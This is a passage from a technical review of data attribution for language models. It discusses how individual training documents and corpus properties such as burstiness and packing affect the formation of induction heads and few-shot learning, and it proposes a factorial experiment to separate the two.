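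A geneticist can take the frequencies from a real population, but there is no natural choice of p, the probability of including each training document. A copyright claim suggests one comparison, between the full corpus and the same corpus without the claimant's work, but it gives no reason to include every other document with probability 0.5 or 0.9.

### Influence that changes during training

Most of these scores describe the finished model, but a document affects the model at some point in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that its influence can change size and even sign as the model learns. They measure influence by sampling many settings of the weights close to the current ones and checking whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. Suppose a fraction π of these settings belong to models that have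 a skill, and the rest to models that lack it. The influence between examples i and j then includes the term

π(1 − π) × (gap in the loss on i) × (gap in the loss on j)

where each gap is the difference in average loss between models with the skill and models without it. The term is largest at π = 1/2, so influence should peak halfway through a transition, most of all for the examples on which the two kinds of model differ most.

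Lee, Smith and colleagues first tested this on a small network that learns which features belong to which objects. The network separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example helps it learn about the sparrow while it is separating animals from plants, but hinders that learning once it starts to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern. They also removed the dog example for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time. Removing it harmed learning about the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped most around epoch 6,000.

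They then tested the idea on induction heads. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights on ordinary text for 15,000 steps. They then repeated the run, but during one 500-step window they counted tokens that complete a repeated pattern four times as much as usual. Every run used the same starting weights and the same order of data.

| When the extra weight was applied | Effect on induction heads |
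|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Formed late, or never became stable |
| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | Little change in timing |
| From step 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed as early as step 5,000, instead of about step 7,000 |

This is good causal evidence that the same kind of text can help at one stage and harm at another, but it comes from one small model with one set of starting weights.

If the result holds more widely, two copies of the same document could earn opposite scores in a single run, rather than merely different ones as with TracIn. A document's credit would then have to be stated for a particular time in training. A leave-one-out effect on the finished model still exists, but it is the net result of everything the document did. Lee, Smith and colleagues warn that scores added up over a whole run, such as TracIn, may combine a harmful early effect with a helpful later one. If the two nearly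 cancel, the total would not show that the document mattered at both stages.

### Scores that hold for one run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, which calculates slopes by working backwards through every training step, gave accurate predictions for language models during fine-tuning. In November 2026, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested it in *MathaMAGICal* on models learning a skill from scratch. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal explanations and computer code. The models practised multiplying and then adding, but were tested on 200 problems that required adding first, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3.

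The method failed over the smaller model's full training run. The slopes grew by about half a per cent at each step, and after 30,518 steps nearly 45 per cent of the scores had overflowed the computer's number format. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues limited the growth and recalculated the scores. In two runs with different seeds, the new scores correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17 and 0.22. With only 12 retrained subsets for each, neither correlation could be distinguished from chance.

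It worked much better over short windows. They took the larger model at four points in training, when it solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems, and scored the blocks of text in the next 100 steps. They removed random sets of blocks and retrained from the same point. The median correlation between the predicted and actual results was at least 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the window where the skill was first appearing. The scores were accurate even when the model solved no problems, because they predict its loss, which can improve before any complete answer is right.

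A block's score barely predicted its value in another run, though. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks again with a different seed, batch size or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), and the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. An accurate score therefore describes a block's role in one particular run, and would be a poor basis for deciding which text to buy for the next model.

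The formats were more consistent. Worked examples and isolated facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 per cent of blocks as in the whole corpus, and this pattern carried over between runs. To measure each format's net benefit, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed it for eight epochs, starting when the skill first began to appear. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

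| Removed text | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal explanations | 143.7 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Worked examples were also the only format that matched the test, so part of their credit may be for teaching the model how to set out its answers.

Earlier training also mattered. In another experiment, they trained one model of 86 million weights on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained on code solved 130 problems, compared with 26 for the one trained on web text. Scores for the arithmetic phase would give the code no credit, although it seems to have prepared the model to learn arithmetic.

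### Abilities that some runs never learn

Two runs with the same data and settings can differ in whether they learn an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the proportion of successful runs generally rose gradually. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably see a sudden leap.

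The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the correct answer. This is evidence that the metric does not create all the jumps. Some much smaller models also learned the skill, which is evidence that a model does not need to reach a particular large size to learn it.

They found the same split with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion weights, and reset each copy's final attention layer and output layer to different random values. They then trained the copies on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10 per cent, one cluster stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25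 per cent, the level of guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around the level of guessing or better. A version with three times as many weights reliably reached that level when exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture.

Resetting the last layers is only a substitute for training from scratch, but the result suggests that the extra questions made a run more likely to learn the format. Average accuracy at 10 per cent describes this effect poorly because it falls between the two clusters.

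In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear in Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each. In a test of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the time varied between seeds.

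In each run, the model's probability for the correct token rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. A smooth rise in log-odds could produce a similar jump, so the jump by itself is weak evidence of a sudden change. In a stronger experiment, they copied the attention patterns of a few heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the model was apparently held back mainly by not having learned where to attend.

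Seeds don't always matter this much, and *PolyPythias* found that training was largely consistent across them. Baherwani and colleagues usually tested a single prompt, which may show differences that a broader benchmark averages out. An ability that depends on the seed can also still be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an early warning sign in small models to predict when each run would acquire the ability. Each prediction was an interval 300 steps wide, and the intervals contained the true time for all 15 held-out seeds.

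For attribution, one response is to score a document by its effect across the whole range of possible training runs. *f-INE* (2025) takes this approach because it finds that influence scores for the same example can differ greatly between seeds, so data that looks unimportant in one run may matter in the next. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that this approach still gives more than one answer. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one training example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different example shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. The first example deserves more credit for what a typical model predicts, and the second for making the models agree.

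When a training run may or may not produce an ability, a document's credit could be the increase it causes in the probability of success. This definition is clear, but the credit takes many runs to measure. If adding a group of documents raises the chance of success from 45 to 55 per cent, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 200 runs with the group and 200 without it. A single document's effect would usually be far smaller.

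## Experiments that vary the documents or the corpus

If documents and corpus properties are separate causes of an ability, a researcher should be able to change one while holding the other fixed, as a grower can plant the same strain in two soils. For example, the researcher could swap in new documents that are just as repetitive as the old ones, or change how much repetition a model learns from without changing the documents. Most experiments change both at once. Deleting the most repetitive documents also makes the corpus less repetitive, and making a corpus more repetitive usually means choosing different documents.

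### Tracing induction heads to training samples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training samples that cause induction heads to form. They retrained the four smallest Pythia models (14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights) with the original settings so they could save the weights more often.

Their influence function estimates a training sample's effect on a single attention head instead of on the model's predictions. They gave the model sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats and measured how strongly an induction head raised the score of the token it should copy. They calculated each sample's influence on this measure using only that head's weights.

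Induction heads form quickly. Chen, Luo and Pan track them with an induction score, a head's average attention to the token it should copy. In the smallest model, the score rises from a noise level of about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 in roughly a thousand steps. They scored all 1,024,000 samples the model trained on during that window, and used a similar window for each larger model.

The top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, so the average sample in that group had up to about nine times as much as the average sample outside it. Many of the top samples had rigid, repetitive formats, such as XML files, LaTeX, source code and database rows. One was the string "Aczg" repeated.

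To check the scores, Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the models, removing the highest-scoring samples in some runs and duplicating them in others. Each change affected about a tenth of the samples in the window (12 per cent for the duplicates in the largest model). Induction heads formed late or stayed weak when the top samples were removed, and formed sooner when they were duplicated. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples made almost no difference.

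Yet the models eventually reached similar induction scores, whether they trained without the influential samples or trained on them twice. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that individual samples determine how fast the heads form, but that the formation of the heads is a "collective property" of the training data. The heads appear once a model has trained on enough text.

They support this reading with several other results. High-scoring samples arrived at a steady rate throughout training, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. The heads kept growing even when training excluded a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. When Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the top samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top samples from earlier or later in training, the substitutes also worked, while random replacements did worse by more than three standard errors.

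### Do samples only set the speed?

The similar final scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The model trained without the influential samples only during the window when the heads normally form, and the remaining 90 per cent of samples carried at least half of the influence. Since influential samples appear at a steady rate, any training after the window would also have included more of them. The heads evidently don't need those particular samples, but we would expect the same result if many samples can substitute for one another.

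The random masking doesn't separate the two causes either. The smallest model trained on 1,024 samples per step, so ignoring 95 per cent of them left about 51. On average, 51 random samples contain the same mixture of XML, code and prose as the full batch, and the same proportion of influential samples. The heads can therefore form on much less data, but the experiment changed neither the kinds of document nor the properties of the corpus.

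The swaps are better evidence for the collective reading because they changed the documents but kept the kind of document the same. It is harder to say what defines the kind. Chen, Luo and Pan also tried adding text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the influential samples, with controls for subject area and for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, but the influential samples still had the strongest effect. Documents with the same short repetitions are therefore not interchangeable, which counts against crediting them all equally based on a simple measure of burstiness.

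Either something about the individual documents matters, or they share a subtler property that the control missed. An experiment with synthetic text favours the second explanation. Chen, Luo and Pan used a language model to extract about 900 templates from the smallest model's 2,000 highest-scoring samples, and then generated new text from the templates. Inserting this text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10 to 16 per cent in all four models. In the largest model, the smallest model's templates raised the score by 10 per cent, while the largest model's own templates raised it by 3 per cent.

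When they added 100,000 samples to the smallest model's training, natural high-scoring samples did better than synthetic ones, probably because the synthetic ones reused the same templates and so were less varied.

None of this tests what happens when a model learns nothing from repetition anywhere in the corpus. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) came close to that test with a two-layer transformer of 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They identified tokens that complete a repeated pattern by measuring how extra weight on each token would affect the model's attention heads. In a medical abstract, for example, the name of an enzyme qualifies only from its second appearance. They then changed how much these tokens counted in the loss, and trained four models at each setting.

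| Weight on tokens that complete a repeated pattern | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Form sooner and grow stronger than normal |
| 4 | Form sooner and grow stronger than normal, often three of them |

The documents stayed the same, and the model still read the repeated tokens as context but didn't learn from predicting them. So the claim that samples only set the speed holds when a model loses a tenth of its samples for a while, but fails when it loses the whole signal for the whole run. Duration matters as well as quantity, since Lee, Smith and colleagues found that extra weight on the same kind of token can help or harm depending on when it is applied.

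Aoyama and colleagues tested intermediate amounts of repetition in natural web text by selecting passages so that a chosen proportion contained a repeated pair of tokens. They kept the batch size and passage length the same. As the proportion rose, induction heads grew faster and ended up stronger, but they didn't start forming significantly earlier. When only 30 per cent of passages had a repeated pair, none formed.

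When the heads began to appear depended mainly on how much text the model processed in each update. According to the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before the heads appear by about 23 per cent, and doubling the passage length by about 35 per cent. The number of weights in the model made no significant difference.

These results are compatible with the speed-up that Chen, Luo and Pan saw, since a score that rises more steeply from the same starting point reaches any given level sooner. But the passages with repetition are also different passages, so this experiment changed both the documents and the amount of repetition.

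The work on Pythia has other limits. The largest model that Chen, Luo and Pan retrained had 160 million weights, and the retraining runs kept Pythia's original seed and data order. They scored samples against one strong induction head in each model. In the largest model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger, so a single head can be a poor measure of the network's overall ability to copy. They also scored samples for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, where the top samples showed looser kinds of repetition, such as a table with a number for each month. They did not retrain those models, so nobody has checked those scores against the effect of changing the data.

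### Induction heads as a stand-in for few-shot ability

Most of these experiments measure induction heads, but the credit question is about in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan measured a form of it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the first 50. The gain from a longer context rose when they strengthened the induction heads and fell when they suppressed them. The researchers acknowledge that some hidden factor might explain both changes. The measure also covers much more than learning from examples. A model could do better on it by copying the names in a news story, without improving at sorting film reviews into "foo" and "bar".

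Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled attention heads and measured few-shot accuracy directly. They found that accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Few heads were both function vector heads and induction heads, but heads of each kind scored fairly high on the measure used to identify the other, so the two kinds aren't completely distinct.

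Training experiments also separate copying from the rest of in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model trained with no signal at positions it could predict by copying. The model became much worse at continuing repeated sequences of random tokens. A control that ignored the same number of random positions showed that the drop was not due to training on fewer positions. The model still acquired abstractive in-context learning, the ability to do tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt.

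Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse and gave models extra practice at copying. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights on four kinds of data, with three seeds each:

- natural text only;
- natural text plus forward copies, each consisting of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again;
- natural text plus reversed copies, in which the 20 tokens come back in the opposite order;
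- natural text plus a random mixture of forward and reversed copies.

At the start of training, a copy came before about half of the natural passages, and this proportion fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size trained for the same number of updates and used the same amount of computation.

In the two smaller model sizes, copying practice produced more induction heads, and they were in earlier layers. In the largest models, natural text produced 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 after forward copies, and its early peaks were higher. Sabry and Belz's claim that the snippets reliably increase induction activity therefore doesn't hold at that size.

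Few-shot ability hardly benefited. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best result with copies was within 0.3 points of the result with natural text at every model size. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or giving the next item in a series, the four kinds of data gave similar results in the smaller models, but natural text was clearly best in the largest.

Sabry and Belz then disabled the 2 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and measured the relative fall in accuracy on the simpler tasks.

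| Training data | 130 million weights | 500 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 22.6% | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| With forward copies | 4.9% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| With reversed copies | 5.3% | 8.3% | 12.9% |
| With both kinds | 19.2% | 12.5% | 8.7% |

Models trained on natural text relied on their top induction heads the most. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on copying creates spare heads that can take over from one another. The figures for the smallest models are noisy, though. Disabling random heads in the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17 per cent.

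This is fair evidence that a model's induction score can rise without better few-shot learning. It is weaker evidence about repetition in natural text, because copies of random tokens differ from the repetition in a novel or a medical abstract. The copies also replaced natural text, since the amount of computation was fixed. Models trained with the copies predicted ordinary text worse at every size, with a perplexity of about 26 against 21.8 for the smallest models and 14.9 against 14.1 for the largest. Seeing less real text may therefore explain some of the missing few-shot gain.

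### The same documents, packed differently

Developers usually train a language model on sequences of a fixed length, which they fill by joining documents end to end. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, compared four ways of doing this, some of which make the sequences burstier than others:

- Random packing joins documents from any source.
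- Same-source packing joins random documents from one source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub.
- Similar-document packing starts with one document and keeps adding the one that shares the most distinctive words with the last.
- Separated documents share a sequence, but the model can't look back from one document into another.

They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on sequences of about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and tested few-shot accuracy on seven text-classification tasks. They measured burstiness by how steeply token frequencies fall off within a sequence, using the exponent in Zipf's law. A lower exponent means a burstier sequence. (Chan and colleagues' exponent described how common the classes were across the whole training set.)

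| Packing method | Exponent, short sequences | Few-shot accuracy | Exponent, long sequences | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.122 | 63.5% | 1.976 | 62.4% |
| Same source | 2.119 | 65.0% | 1.951 | 66.0% |
| Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9% | 1.925 | 69.5% |
| Separated documents | 2.119 | 70.5% | 1.952 | 71.2% |

Every model trained for 38,400 steps on the same documents, about 150 billion tokens from seven sources. The text still differed between methods, because the last document in a sequence is cut off when space runs out, and the cuts fall in different places under each method. But these differences must be tiny compared with 150 billion tokens.

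Packing similar documents together raised accuracy by 7 points over random packing in both settings. A datamodel whose only input is the list of included documents would predict the same accuracy for every row of the table. So the arrangement of a corpus can affect few-shot learning even when its contents stay the same, and scores assigned only to documents can't include that effect.

The experiment's evidence on burstiness is less clear. Among the first three methods, few-shot accuracy rose with the burstiness of the sequences. But separated documents beat same-source packing by more than 5 points in both settings, though their exponents were almost identical. Zhao, Qu and colleagues think the real cause may be distraction. They joined pairs of unrelated documents and found that, 256 tokens into the second one, models on average still gave 45 to 52 per cent of their attention to the first.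 Packing similar documents together makes the earlier text more relevant, and separating documents removes the distraction.

Better packing also seems to have improved training in general, not only in-context learning. With short sequences, packing similar documents together lowered perplexity on new text from 9.2 to 8.6 and raised accuracy on factual questions asked without a supporting passage from 10.3 to 11.3 per cent. Chan and colleagues' trade-off, in which more burstiness weakened memorizing, did not appear here.

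The reported variation in accuracy comes from 16 random choices of the examples in the prompt, and doesn't show how much accuracy would change if the models were retrained with a new seed. One run took 40 hours on 128 graphics processors, so repeating every run several times would take a lot of computing time. A gap of 7 points is much larger than the variation between seeds that *PolyPythias* usually found, but the gap of 1.5 points between random and same-source packing with short sequences might be noise.

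### What each experiment held fixed

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Luo and Pan, removal and duplication | About a tenth of the samples in one window, chosen by score | Model, seed and the other samples | Speed at which induction heads form, but not their eventual strength |
| Chen, Luo and Pan, swaps | Which influential samples the model saw | Stage of training and selection by score | Little, while random replacements did worse |
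| Wang and Murfet | Weight on tokens that complete a repeated pattern | Documents and architecture | Whether induction heads form, how soon and how many |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Proportion of passages with a repeated pair | Batch size and passage length | Strength of induction heads, but not clearly their starting point |
| Sabry and Belz | Amount and direction of copying practice | Architecture and total computation | Induction scores and perplexity, but hardly benchmark accuracy |
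| Zhao, Qu and colleagues | Which documents share a sequence, and whether the model can look across them | Documents, architecture and number of steps | Few-shot accuracy, and language modelling generally |

Wang and Murfet changed something across the whole corpus while keeping the documents the same, and so did Zhao, Qu and colleagues. Neither group repeated its experiment on a different set of documents, so we don't know whether the effect would have been the same size there.

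### The missing factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors it studies. Here, a researcher would take several document sets, train on each at several levels of a corpus property such as burstiness, and repeat every combination with several seeds. The outcome should be few-shot accuracy, with the induction score as a second measure. With two document sets and two levels, invented accuracies for four possible results might look like this:

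| Result | Set A, low burstiness | Set A, high | Set B, low burstiness | Set B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only burstiness matters | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Only the documents matter | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Both matter, and their effects add | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| The effects interact | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

If only burstiness matters, a developer could exchange set A for set B without loss, and a document would deserve credit only for what it adds to the corpus's burstiness. If only the documents matter, burstiness at most indicates where the useful documents are, and researchers would have to search set B for whatever set A lacks.

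If the effects add, more burstiness adds 10 points with either set, and set B scores 10 points higher than set A at either level. A researcher could report both differences without qualification, at least for these sets and levels. But each factor's share of the variance would still depend on which sets and levels the researcher chose.

If the effects interact as in the last row, burstiness adds nothing to accuracy for set A and 20 points for set B. An analysis of variance would split the variance into three equal shares, as it did for data and architecture. The owner of either set could decide what to do from the four accuracies, but not from those shares.

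All four accuracies might also come out the same, which could mean that the ability is robust to both factors, or only that the sets and levels were too similar. This could well happen by the end of training, since the retrained Pythia models converged. The researcher should record accuracy throughout training to catch any difference in how fast the models learn.

The choice of document sets could determine the result. Two large random samples of one corpus would show almost no effect of documents because they are nearly alike, so the sets need to differ in kind, such as news, computer code and discussion forums. But code is naturally more repetitive than news, so document type and burstiness would be correlated, as with the plants that root in richer soil. The researcher would have to create both high and low burstiness within each set.

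Packing can do this, but it also changes how much unrelated text distracts the model. The token weights that Wang and Murfet used avoid that problem because they leave every document and its neighbours in place. However, they change how much the model learns from repetition, not how much repetition there is. Finding the same pattern with both methods would be more convincing than finding it with one.

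Some combinations of corpus properties are impossible. Aoyama and colleagues crossed the properties they studied in synthetic text, which should have given 12 token distributions, but they could build and test only nine. If no token affects the next, all tokens behave alike, so there can't be separate categories. Such properties aren't fully separate causes, and no experiment can vary them independently.

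Repeated seeds matter most for detecting an interaction. If few-shot accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, a two-by-two design needs two seeds per combination to detect an average burstiness effect of 5 points at two standard errors. It needs six per combination to detect a 5-point difference in that effect between the two document sets. An ability that never appears in some runs would require more seeds.

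In a small-scale precedent on a toy task, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested, using data that a model could also classify perfectly by counting opening and closing brackets. They compared three versions of the training data and trained 100 models on each, combining 10 seeds with 10 random orderings. With the original data, most models learned to count and some learned to check the nesting. When Wang and Murfet added almost nested sequences, all 100 models learned to count. A single run per version could easily have missed this effect, because a model trained on the original data would probably have learned to count anyway.

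The main obstacle to scaling up is compute. Three document sets, three levels and six seeds make 54 runs. At the size that Zhao, Qu and colleagues used, each run takes about 5,120 hours of graphics-processor time, so the whole design would take roughly 276,000 hours. The small Pythia models would need much less. Chen, Luo and Pan used about 800 hours for all their training and evaluation. But the smallest models may be too weak at few-shot tasks to show a difference, which is one reason researchers measure induction heads instead.
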